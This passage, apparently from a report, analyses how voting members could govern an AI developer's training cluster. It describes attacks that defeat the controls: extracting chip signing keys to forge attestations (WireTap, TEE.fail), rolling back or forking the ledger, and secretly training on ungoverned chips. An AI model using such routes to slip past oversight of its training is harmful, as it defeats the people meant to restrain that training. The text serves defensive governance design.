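HCSEC dealt with this problem by using a secure building that both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved for holding all of Huawei's source code. New staff worked under escort until they received clearance, typically after six months. These precautions slowed the centre's expansion. Reviewers could do their core work only in the building, so they had less time for it when the pandemic limited how many people could enter. A training cluster could put one auditor in such a building and let the other members vote on the auditor's report. Those members would then depend on the auditor's independence as well as its skill.

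Cryptography can sometimes let members check code without reading any of it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In the example of the settings file, the developer could publish the file's hash and a proof that the file with this hash schedules the test at least every 24 hours. The members would check the proof without seeing the learning rate or anything else in the file, and the launcher would then confirm that it had loaded the file with that hash. This is practical for one small file, but a similar proof covering every calculation in a frontier training run would probably take far more computing power than the run itself.

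An attested checker is cheaper and more flexible. The members write a program that examines source code and returns yes or no, and they run it inside a TEE. The developer encrypts its code so that only this program can read it, and the TEE outputs only the answer. The checker could contain an AI reviewer, which would let a competitor's model examine the code without the competitor seeing it. The developer would want to inspect the checker beforehand in case it leaked secrets through its answers, so each side would have to review some of the other's software.

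With either method, members learn only what they think to ask about. For example, a proof that the nightly test still runs would not reveal that the developer had added the test's answers to the training data.

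## Physical access to the machines and custody by another party

The members may have read every line of 40fa and compiled it themselves, but the admission service will send the cluster's keys to any machine that presents that measurement under a valid signature. This is safe as long as the signing key stays inside the chip. In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract the key using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A developer that owns its cluster has that access to every server in it.

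### WireTap and TEE.fail

The researchers published two attacks four weeks apart. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the cost and time of each. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the vulnerable Intel processors.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
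| Access | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Vulnerable processors | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, with DDR5 memory |
| What the researchers extracted | A key for signing SGX attestations | A key for signing SGX and TDX attestations; on AMD, the keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine |

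TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP, isolates a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work had put the price of equipment for physical attacks at around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss them as something only well-funded laboratories could do. The team built its own equipment from second-hand parts.

Someone with the stolen Intel key can sign an attestation containing any measurement. The TEE.fail team signed one with nonsense measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data in TEEs, and received the secret that its genuine nodes share. The TEE.fail team also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work on a GPU with no TEE protection, by presenting an attestation from a different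 computer as their own.

The developer would need to open only one of the cluster's 1,250 servers. A technician takes an approved server out of its rack, supposedly for repair, and someone extracts its signing key. The developer then starts its own program on an unprotected machine and uses the key to sign an attestation that contains 40fa. Because the signature is genuine and the measurement is approved, the admission service sends the checkpoint key. The developer can now decrypt the model's weights and continue training with 9c3e, the version the auditor refused. In the ledger, this would look like a routine replacement, since the cluster in the earlier example has about three interruptions a day and roughly two of them require a replacement server.

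A lone insider would find this much harder. The Ritual engineer points out that large cloud companies protect their data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, and that bringing in equipment, fitting it to a live server and retrieving the data would involve several people, any of whom might talk. Good building security therefore makes up for much of the chips' weakness against a lone insider. But the guards in a developer's own building work for the developer, so they offer little protection if the company's leaders order the attack.

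### The chip makers' position, and what changed in 2026

Intel responded to TEE.fail by standing by its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view of SEV-SNP in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan any mitigations.

This position is defensible for the customers the companies had in mind, because server TEEs are meant for data centres whose operator keeps strangers away from the machines. The guarantee therefore depends on a trustworthy custodian, but in a developer-owned cluster the custodian is the party that the vote is supposed to restrain. CCF relies on Howard and colleagues' assumption that a TEE works as intended once it has passed attestation, and that assumption fails in this case.

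Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An older version of SGX for desktop computers resisted attacks of this kind, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Restoring the stronger protection would mean redesigning the part of the processor that encrypts memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Researchers in the Trustless TEE Initiative hope to build chips in which probing would tend to destroy the signing key, but the programme for the signing component alone will take four years.

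*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, which uses software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Members could exclude Milan, an old generation, from the class of machines they approve. They cannot avoid TEE.fail this way if they want to use current Intel servers. The published tests did not cover the processors that NVIDIA makes for its own Vera Rubin racks, so it is unclear whether those are vulnerable.

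### Attested networks added a second check

Blockchain networks had the most immediate problem, because several let anyone with a valid attestation join. WireTap advised them to require further permission before treating a new node as trusted. The Ritual engineer reviewed the networks' responses and found that every network that published one either already had some admission control beyond attestation or added it.

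Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, said its BuilderNet service needed no changes and that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. BuilderNet already restricted membership with a list of permitted network addresses. Secret Network lets servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Any other server must be whitelisted or approved by a governance vote. The Internet Computer, another network, also admits its hardware providers by voting on proposals. Only one of its 49 groups of machines used TEEs, and that one was a test.

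This is the best practical evidence for member approval of nodes. People who had built businesses on attestation concluded that a valid attestation wasn't enough and that somebody also had to decide whose machines to trust. In a training cluster, an admission vote can make that decision. If members approve named processors, a forged attestation from an unknown chip fails.

But these networks were trying to keep out strangers, whereas the members of a governed cluster have put the developer's own servers on the approved list. If the developer extracts the key of one of these servers, it can forge an attestation that carries the identity of an approved chip. A more careful list can't prevent this when the attacker owns the listed machines.

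The list still limits how widely the developer can use one stolen key. Each key belongs to a particular chip, so the admission service could easily detect a thousand machines using the same one. The developer would have to open many approved machines to add many unapproved ones to the cluster, but would only have to open one to obtain the checkpoint key.

### A host that signs for its machines

A custody endorsement is a statement by an identified party about who physically controls a machine and whether it is protected from tampering. Some clouds already provide a version of it. Azure's attestation includes a chain of Microsoft signatures showing that the machine is in Azure, and AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that ties an attestation to the company. When the Ritual engineer compared the clouds, Google had no equivalent for Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines,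 so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that appeared to come from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on an equivalent.

Intel's general solution is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Every Intel platform has an identifier that appears in its attestations, and the endorsement is a signed statement that this identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, checks the signature on the endorsement and confirms that both documents contain the same identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format. Intel has released open-source tools that create and evaluate endorsements, but no known training cluster uses them.

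Sakurai has built a similar system that any organisation can run and that also works with AMD's chips. The organisation can revoke its endorsement of a machine without waiting for the chip maker. The system adds about five milliseconds to each check. Sakurai tested a prototype of the software on rented cloud machines.

All of these systems rely on the signer's honesty. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it, and Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's own machines. So if a developer signed for the servers in its own building, the members would learn nothing useful, because nobody doubted that the servers were there.

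The draft allows the signer and the owner to be different parties, so a better arrangement could have an inspectorate examine the developer's servers and sign for them. The admission service could accept only the inspectorate's endorsements, so that a signature would mean an outsider had recently seen the machine intact.

The endorsement has to be recent because it describes the machine at one moment. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how a dishonest data-centre operator could hand endorsed machines to an attacker without resetting their identifiers. A stolen server would also keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or somebody acted on the theft. If endorsements lasted a month, the inspectorate would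 have to return every month, but the developer would have much less time to exploit a missing server.

Flashbots has also developed Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties the attestation to evidence from a second security component in the server, the TPM, with a certificate from the data centre. It can also measure the software that manages the virtual machines, which POE does not. Flashbots has a prototype running on Google Cloud. The system would detect an attacker who combined evidence from a machine in a data centre with evidence from a machine in a basement. Members would have to trust the TPM's maker, and would still have to trust the data centre not to attack its own hardware, so the system is no better than POE against such attacks when the developer houses the cluster itself.

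### Human witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that work on blockchains and confidential computing, keeps a registry that links the identifiers of individual processors to the places where members have verified them, so it does not rely on the host's signature alone. Witnesses visit each machine before it is added. According to Sakurai, each addition then needs a majority vote of the alliance. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, says that several members check and sign every entry so that no single group controls the registry.

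This is close to a vote over nodes, since independent parties vote on particular machines based partly on what a witness saw. Users of the registry have to trust the witnesses, the majority and, after the witnesses leave, the data centre. Only the human witnessing was in operation when the Ritual engineer reviewed the project. Two further levels, one using TPM evidence and one using continuous monitoring, existed only as specifications.

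The Ritual engineer objects that visiting every processor does not scale. That is true of an open network with machines around the world, but less true of a training cluster in one building. If a witness needed ten minutes for each server, 1,250 servers would take about 208 hours, or five working weeks for one person. A cluster ten times larger would take one person about a year, or a team of twelve about a month. The initial inspection is therefore feasible, but witnessing the daily replacements and anything that happens at night would require a permanent presence.

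### Enclosures, seals and resident inspectors

Petrie and Aarne discuss two kinds of enclosure for AI hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion as it happens and erases its keys or permanently disables the chip.

Only an enclosure that reacts to tampering in time can prevent the loss of a secret such as the checkpoint key. Ansari's preferred standard, making tampering evident, works well if members want to know how much computing a developer has done, because the developer would have to falsify the evidence continually. But if members discover a broken seal after the weights have leaked, that evidence can only support a penalty, since the weights cannot be recovered.

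Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for small security modules. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. No known product protects a frontier AI server in this way. A B200 chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a way in for an attacker's tools. Parts also fail, and opening the enclosure to replace one is hard to distinguish from a break-in. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the enclosure can stay shut after a few failures. Larger enclosures are quicker to design but give an attacker more GPUs for each successful break-in.

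Members would have to trust whoever designed and sealed the enclosure, and everyone who handled the hardware before it was sealed. Petrie and Aarne also think nation states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate what each additional device would cost to break. Better enclosures might therefore stop a company acting alone but not one backed by its state.

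Seals and cameras need much less engineering. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have used seals for decades. The members would need to control the cameras and receive the footage directly, because a developer could edit footage from its own cameras. They would also need inspectors who know what an altered server looks like. Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to bypass the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, though they note that people have apparently bypassed some Cold War seals.

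Inspectors are much more likely to detect tampering if the developer has to alter many servers. If inspectors examine 50 of the 1,250 servers each month, chosen at random, and the developer has altered 100, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered server is more than 98%. If the developer has altered only one, the chance is 4%. Sampling would therefore probably catch a developer that was secretly converting a large part of the cluster, but would probably miss one that altered a single server to get a key.

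Inspectors most need to watch servers when they are removed for repair. The admission service could cancel a server's approval as soon as it left its rack, so that a key extracted later could not be used to join the cluster. It could also require an inspector to look at any server that had been out of contact before readmitting it. With about three interruptions a day on 1,250 servers, a small resident team could manage this. At the 80 failures a day that Salpekar and colleagues expect for 100,000 GPUs, this work would need several people on every shift, and each inspection would delay a repair that the developer wants done within minutes.

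### More sites and more copies of the key

Members might spread machines among several independent operators to depend less on one building. The Ritual engineer says that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. If five operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to reveal that the others have falsified the result, but if all five hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it.

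In an invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five sites during a training run, independently of the others. The chance that all five falsify a result is about three in ten million. The chance that at least one leaks a shared secret is 23%, compared with 5% for a single site.

The admission service must protect the integrity of its decisions about who may join and the confidentiality of the checkpoint key. Members could run the ledger's nodes on their own premises, as suggested earlier, so that the developer couldn't switch off the vote. With CCF as it stands, that would put a full set of the service's keys in every member's building. It also wouldn't bring the full integrity benefit of distributing the nodes, because in CCF the other nodes don't outvote one that sends false information.

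The members could split the checkpoint key so that at least three of the five sites must cooperate to release it. With the same invented figures, the chance that an attacker gets the key from the sites falls to about 0.1%. The Ritual engineer warns that computing with split secrets takes extra time and network traffic, which would rule it out for training. But an admission service hands out keys only when machines join or restart, which happens a few times a day in a cluster of this size, so a delay of a second or two would hardly matter.

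The training servers are still a problem, because they need usable keys and are all in the developer's building. Each server could be given a key to only the part of the model that it holds. If the model were spread over 50 servers, the developer would have to open about 50 of them to get all of it, and the monthly sample of 50 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of those. But some common training methods pass all of the weights through every server, so any one server could record the whole model. The developer would have to give up those methods, which might slow training considerably. No known published design for a governed cluster divides the keys in this way.

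### The developer's building or somebody else's

Renting servers from an independent host, as many developers already do for some of their computing, restores the separation of roles that TEEs are meant to provide. As *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains, the cloud company then runs the chip, the chip maker secures it and the customer controls the data.

If the cluster is in the developer's own building, the developer's staff repair the servers, its guards decide who comes in, and its managers know when inspectors are due. The members would therefore have to supply almost all of the physical security themselves. Inspectors stationed there permanently, with their own cameras and the right to examine any server at any hour, might be enough against a company that feared exposure. But the developer would be paying for the building they worked in, and could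 make their work unpleasant in many small ways.

With an independent host, the developer's administrators work remotely and the host's technicians handle the hardware. Others have reason to trust the endorsements the host signs, because it is not the party being restrained. A developer that wanted a server's signing key would have to persuade or bribe someone at the host, and a host with many customers has a strong reason to refuse. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying of clouds in general that a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions of dollars.

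That reason to refuse is weaker if the developer is the host's largest customer or the host owns part of the developer. A host that built a data centre for one tenant may have no useful independence from that tenant. The host might also want the weights for itself, particularly if it trains its own models. One benefit of this last risk is that the developer would want cameras and inspectors in the building as much as the other members do.

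For a vote meant to bind a whole company, an independent host with outside inspectors is much more promising, and it needs no new hardware. It is less promising if the developer has its government's support and the host is in the same country. The Ritual engineer cites national security letters, which are US government demands for records that bar the recipient from telling the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters cover only records, so a state would need other powers to access a server, but that access would be just as hidden from the members.

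Moving the cluster to a host abroad would put the building, but not the chip maker, out of that government's direct reach. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the key that signs a chip's attestations or the secret that key is derived from. A government that could compel the maker to hand over the key or secret could forge an attestation without sending anyone to the data centre.

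## Training elsewhere, restarting the service and switching it off

An operator can get around a vote by training on machines the vote doesn't cover, starting a new voting service with rules the operator wrote, restoring an old copy of the existing service, or switching the machines off. None of these requires forging an attestation or opening a server. The table assumes that the admission service runs on CCF and holds the key to the model's checkpoints.

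| What the operator does | Can the vote prevent it? | Do outsiders find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on machines outside the governed cluster | No | Not from the vote |
| Starts a new service under its own constitution | No, but the new service lacks the old one's keys | Yes, if they know the old service's certificate |
| Restores an old copy of the ledger | Yes, if enough members refuse to reopen the service | Yes, if they kept recent records |
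| Stops the machines | No | Yes, though perhaps not why |

### The same run on the other 20% of the chips

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example are 80% of the developer's chips. The other 2,500, which serve customers and run experiments, are outside the vote. A run that takes 12 weeks on the governed cluster uses 120,000 GPU-weeks. On the other chips it would take

120,000 ÷ 2,500 = 48 weeks,

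which is four times as long, or 36 weeks longer. In general, if a developer governs a share g of its chips, moving a run to the rest multiplies its length by g/(1 − g). A developer that governs half its chips loses no time. One that governs 95% has to wait 19 times as long, which for this run is more than four years.

These figures assume that all the chips are equally fast and that the developer starts from scratch. With a usable checkpoint from week six, it would have only 24 weeks of work left, so locking the checkpoints doubles the time it needs. It would also have to take the 2,500 chips away from its customers and researchers, or rent others.

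A 36-week delay could matter a great deal to a company in a race, but governing a fixed percentage of the chips gives less protection as the total grows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs more than quadrupled each year over the preceding decade. If this developer's stock of chips quadrupled in a year and it still governed 80% of them, it would have 10,000 ungoverned GPUs and could do the same run in 12 weeks. The members would therefore do better to limit the number of ungoverned chips than their share of the total.

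### Counting all large compute

The members can enforce such a limit only if they know how many chips the developer has. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, write that inspectors have to confirm both that a developer has accounted for all the large uses of its known clusters and that it has no hidden ones. A cheating developer will choose whichever route is less likely to expose it, so good evidence about the governed cluster can't make up for poor evidence about the rest.

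Baker and colleagues count chips because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. They call a use of computing power "large-scale" if it would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, a definition that would include the run on 2,500 GPUs.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory that would show who owns how many chips by following each chip from the factory to its final owner and recording later sales and losses. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so inspectors could count new chips at the source. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and governments might not be able to locate many of them. The directory also wouldn't show what a chip is running or who has rented it.

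Power data can show that chips are working, and roughly how hard. At up to 1,200 watts per B200, the 2,500 GPUs would draw up to about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. In a data centre that used 300 megawatts, this would be 1% of the total, and an estimate with a 5% margin of error could miss it. Power use alone also wouldn't show whether the GPUs were running the auditor's approved code, 40fa, or the refused version, 9c3e. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and a reliable way to predict a training job's power use as unfinished work.

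A training transcript is a record of a run's data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip saves, at random times, a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors pick chips from the directory, read the hashes and ask for transcripts of the runs that produced them. They then test whether a transcript is genuine by repeating short stretches of the training on a neutral set of machines, which keeps the developer's data secret.

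If the directory is complete, detecting a hidden run takes few inspections. Suppose a fifth of the developer's chips are working on a hidden run and each chip saves a hash about once every ten days. After a month, a chip chosen at random has about a 19% chance of holding a hash from that run, so inspecting 11 chips gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one such hash. If the 2,500 chips are missing from the directory, the inspectors could examine every listed chip and find nothing.

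A transcript can show how the developer trained a declared model, but it can't rule out undeclared ones. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise forgeries, which Shavit left as an open problem. Researchers had already published ways to fool an earlier version of the test. Some chips would also need exemptions, because firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

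Verified cluster configuration shows which chips can exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit a cluster. A fixed set of chips can be tied together in the factory, or each chip can check the identity of the others and enforce a cap that only a regulator can raise. Such verification would help inspectors confirm that a developer had reported all the machines in a run. It wouldn't show what the machines were computing or cover chips that lack the mechanism. Someone who tampered with just a few devices might use them to connect two clusters that were supposed to be separate.

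Hardware evidence therefore leaves gaps that reports from the developer's staff might have to fill. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes simpler and closer to ready than most of the hardware, but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Diverting a fifth of a company's chips for 48 weeks would be hard to hide from the people who normally use them.

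### Training spread over several sites

The developer could also divide the 2,500 GPUs among five sites with 500 each. In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. The sites need to communicate much less with each other than the chips within a site do, so the connections between them can be slow, as they are in the internet-based system *Agora*.

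When training is split across sites, an inspector at one of them would see a fairly small cluster. Baker and colleagues therefore treat all the chips one owner controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. If the sites belong to different companies, Shavit suggests monitoring all the owners as if they were one, but covering more chips takes many more inspections. He estimates that catching a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations with 90% probability would take 60 chip inspections a year among 100,000 chips and about 6,000 among ten million.

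O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to cause the most trouble for limits on cluster size and for attestations of what a cluster is doing, because inspectors may not know how many clusters belong to one run. Distributed training matters less for licences that each chip needs to operate. A governed run could also use several sites, since an admission service can check a machine anywhere, but the members would then need inspectors at each site.

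### Restarting the voting service

Honest operators sometimes have to restart a voting service. CCF stops accepting changes, including votes, if half or more of its nodes fail at once or the operator switches them off. The operator can then use a procedure called disaster recovery.

Suppose seven members govern the admission service, and any five of them can unlock its secrets. A restart has four steps:

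1. The operator starts a node in recovery mode from a saved copy of the ledger. The node restores the public records, including the votes. Copies can differ in length, so Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* advises operators to use the one with the latest signed entry.
2. The node creates a new service identity, which is a key pair with a certificate. Users' software will not recognise it until someone distributes the new certificate.
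3. A member proposes to open the restarted service, and the others vote. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, the proposal has to name both the old and the new identity, so a yes vote applies to one particular restart and the ledger shows when the identity changed.
4. Members submit their recovery shares, which are pieces of a key. With five shares, the TEE can rebuild the key and decrypt the private records, including the checkpoint key.

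The standard method makes each share a point on a curve. If any two members should be able to recover the key, the curve is a straight line, the key is the point where it crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point on the line. Two members can work out the line from their points and so find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A threshold of five uses a curve that takes five points to determine, so four members acting together learn nothing about the key.

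The operator can therefore restart the software on its own, but it can't decrypt the private records unless it controls five shares. The high threshold also means that if three of the seven members lose their shares while the service is down, nobody can recover the checkpoint key, and every checkpoint becomes permanently useless. This is worse than a voter being absent, which only delays a decision.

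The members should also check how the service is set up. According to Microsoft's *Configuration Options*, the file that starts a new service lists its first members and sets the recovery threshold. Another setting lets a restarted node read its secrets from a sealed copy, encrypted by TEE hardware, instead of rebuilding them from members' shares. Microsoft's *Releases* shows that this feature, called "sealing-recovery", was still under development in March 2026. It would help a host recover quickly from a power cut, but the members could no longer keep the secrets locked. Pre-release versions also let the operator supply a new constitution during a restart, so members should read the constitution again before they vote to reopen the service.

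An operator can start a new service without the old members' help. It could list its own subsidiaries as members and have them approve 9c3e unanimously. The machines would produce genuine attestations, and the ledger would look orderly. But the new service would have a different identity and no key to the old checkpoints, so the developer could use it only to begin a new run. The main risk is that a customer or official who didn't know the original identity might mistake the new service's votes for the original's. The old members could prevent this by publishing the original certificate.

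### Rollbacks, forks and the records outsiders need

A restart can also undo a vote. Suppose the members withdraw their approval of 40fa on Monday because they found a serious flaw, and CCF records the decision as entry 5,200. On Tuesday the operator reports that all the nodes have failed, and offers a copy of the ledger that ends at entry 5,000, when 40fa was still approved. Returning to an earlier state is called a rollback. The rollback might be accidental, since Howard and colleagues warn that disaster recovery may not preserve every completed entry.

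To detect a rollback, members need records that the operator can't alter. CCF hashes the ledger's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This hash, the root, changes if anyone changes an entry, and the nodes sign it regularly. A receipt for an entry contains a signed root and the hashes that connect the entry to it, about 13 in a ledger of this length. Anyone can check the receipt without access to the service.

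An auditor with a receipt for entry 5,200 could therefore prove that Monday's vote took place. But a receipt covers only one entry, so each outsider should also keep the latest ledger head, which is the signed root and its position. If the restored ledger stops before that position, or has a different root there, entries are missing or changed. A head saved last week wouldn't reveal the loss of Monday's vote.

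Members also have to compare their ledger heads, because an operator might create a fork, two ledgers with the same beginning but different continuations, and show one to the auditor and the other to a government. In normal operation, CCF guards against this by making a crashed node rejoin as a new one instead of resuming from its saved files. But an operator could restart two services from the same old copy and ask different members to open each one. With a threshold of five out of seven, any two groups large enough to unlock the secrets share at least three members. If the operator controls two members, at least one independent member would have to help both services. Members can prevent this by refusing to approve a second successor to the same service.

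Receipts prove what a ledger contained but can't replace a lost ledger. Microsoft says CCF can't formally guarantee that data will survive, because the code that saves it runs outside the TEE and the operator has to keep the backups. Outsiders should therefore store full copies of the ledger; private data in them stays encrypted. Recent pre-release versions of CCF let outsiders download the ledger files directly from a node, but only if the operator has enabled the feature.

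A public log of restarts would make the members less dependent on their own records. *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), a draft technical standard, proposes that whoever recovers a sealed digital asset should register the recovery in a log and receive a receipt. Without such a record, someone can recreate the asset elsewhere and leave no trace that others can check. A dishonest operator could still fail to register a restart, but members could refuse to open a service whose restart wasn't in the log.

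The training run's own checkpoints need similar protection. If the model failed the nightly safety test in week six, the developer could load the checkpoint from week five and repeat the week with approved code until a version passed. Every attestation would still be valid. To expose this, the launcher could record each checkpoint's hash and sequence number in the ledger and require a vote before loading an older one.

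### Assigning blame with IA-CCF

These records depend on the TEEs working. If an attacker breaks the TEEs, CCF can no longer guarantee a correct ledger or identify the member responsible. In *IA-CCF*, Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) built a prototype for this situation. Each member runs its own nodes and signs a statement accepting responsibility for those nodes' keys. Unlike CCF, the prototype can tolerate false information from nodes, as long as fewer than a third of them misbehave.

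IA-CCF can still assign blame when more nodes misbehave, even all of them. With four nodes, every receipt needs three signatures. Suppose the auditor has a receipt showing that entry 5,200 withdrew 40fa, and the developer produces one showing a different entry 5,200. Any two groups of three share at least two of the four nodes, so at least two nodes must have signed both receipts. The signatures identify the members that run those nodes. All four nodes could collude to rewrite the ledger, but they couldn't change the receipt the auditor already had.

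Some false records involve no contradictory signatures, such as when all the nodes record the same wrong result for a vote. An auditor can detect these by replaying the recorded requests from a saved state and comparing the results. Shamis and colleagues rely on an outside enforcer, such as a court or arbitrator, to obtain the ledger from the members. A member that fails to hand it over by the deadline is also punished, because otherwise the guilty could hide the evidence. This could be unfair to a member that was honest but slow, so Shamis and colleagues recommend generous deadlines.

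Producing the receipts used as evidence slowed the prototype by only about 7%, from 51,209 transactions a second to 47,841, which is still far more than a voting service needs. But the prototype doesn't assign blame to nodes that stop working or fail to issue receipts, and it can assign blame to individual members only if they run their own nodes. It also covers only the ledger, so if the developer trained 9c3e on its 2,500 ungoverned GPUs, no receipt would contradict another.

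Proof of misconduct can show which members behaved honestly, so that those members can expel the others and withhold future keys from them. It can also support legal penalties, but it can't undo training or recover leaked weights. On a simple calculation, only a penalty more than twice its expected gain would deter a developer that expected to be caught half the time. If the developer thought one forbidden run would give it a decisive lead over its competitors, perhaps no realistic fine would be enough.

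### Switching the machines off

Outsiders would soon notice if the operator stopped its machines, but they might not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Members may be able to stop a run by withholding a key, but they can't make an owner supply the electricity, staff and repairs needed to keep it going.

If the vote is meant to prevent dangerous training, this asymmetry is mostly harmless, because a stopped run can't make the model more dangerous. It matters more to a partner firm that has paid for a share of the finished model, or to an auditor who needs the machines to complete a test. The developer could also switch off the voting service and offer to restart it only under a constitution that gave the developer more votes. The members could refuse and keep the checkpoints locked, but the developer could then abandon the run, and the partner firm would lose its investment.

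The members might prepare to continue training without the developer by keeping the code, the data and encrypted checkpoints with an independent host. They would also need thousands of GPUs there and enough recovery shares to unlock the model. If the developer holds two of seven shares and unlocking the model takes five, the others can continue without it. But they can also take its model whenever they agree to, so the developer would probably reject the arrangement. If unlocking takes six, the others need at least one of the developer's shares, and the developer could end the run by withholding both.

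## Governments, auditors and partner firms as voting members

A member that loses a vote, or that the developer ignores, needs something besides its vote that it can withhold from the developer. The company that owns the machines has the most obvious leverage, and two of the five leading developers use machines owned by another company.

### Who owns the machines

Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use machines that their parent companies own. Epoch AI notes that xAI was once the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute, but SpaceX has since acquired it and it is now called SpaceXAI.

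The capacity figures below are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They give the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match each developer's hardware.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 | Who owns most of it | A large site and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Stargate Abilene (Oracle) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | |
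| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Prometheus (Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) |

Some of these estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The ranking has since changed, and by late 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI puts it at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, ahead of Abilene with 1.019 million.

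A developer that rents its cluster is still the operator, but it has to share physical control with the host. Meta controls everything at Prometheus. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, so SpaceXAI operates there without an outside host and also hosts a competitor.

The host may be several companies. Augment's investor newsletter *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. One firm might then own the chips, another might own the building, and a third might employ the technicians. A voting agreement would need to bind whichever of them can open a server. Outsiders would have trouble working out these arrangements from public accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that the largest deals appear in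 the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals.

### Cloud partners

A cloud company can cut the power, disconnect the network or keep the developer's technicians out. It can do this without a gated secret, and it can act against every machine on its site, including any the vote doesn't cover.

A host's contract may not let it act quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Elon Musk describes it as a 180-day lease, followed by the same right to cancel. The 12-week (84-day) training run in the earlier example would finish before a 90-day notice ran out. To enforce a vote in time, a host would need a contract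 that let it suspend service at once.

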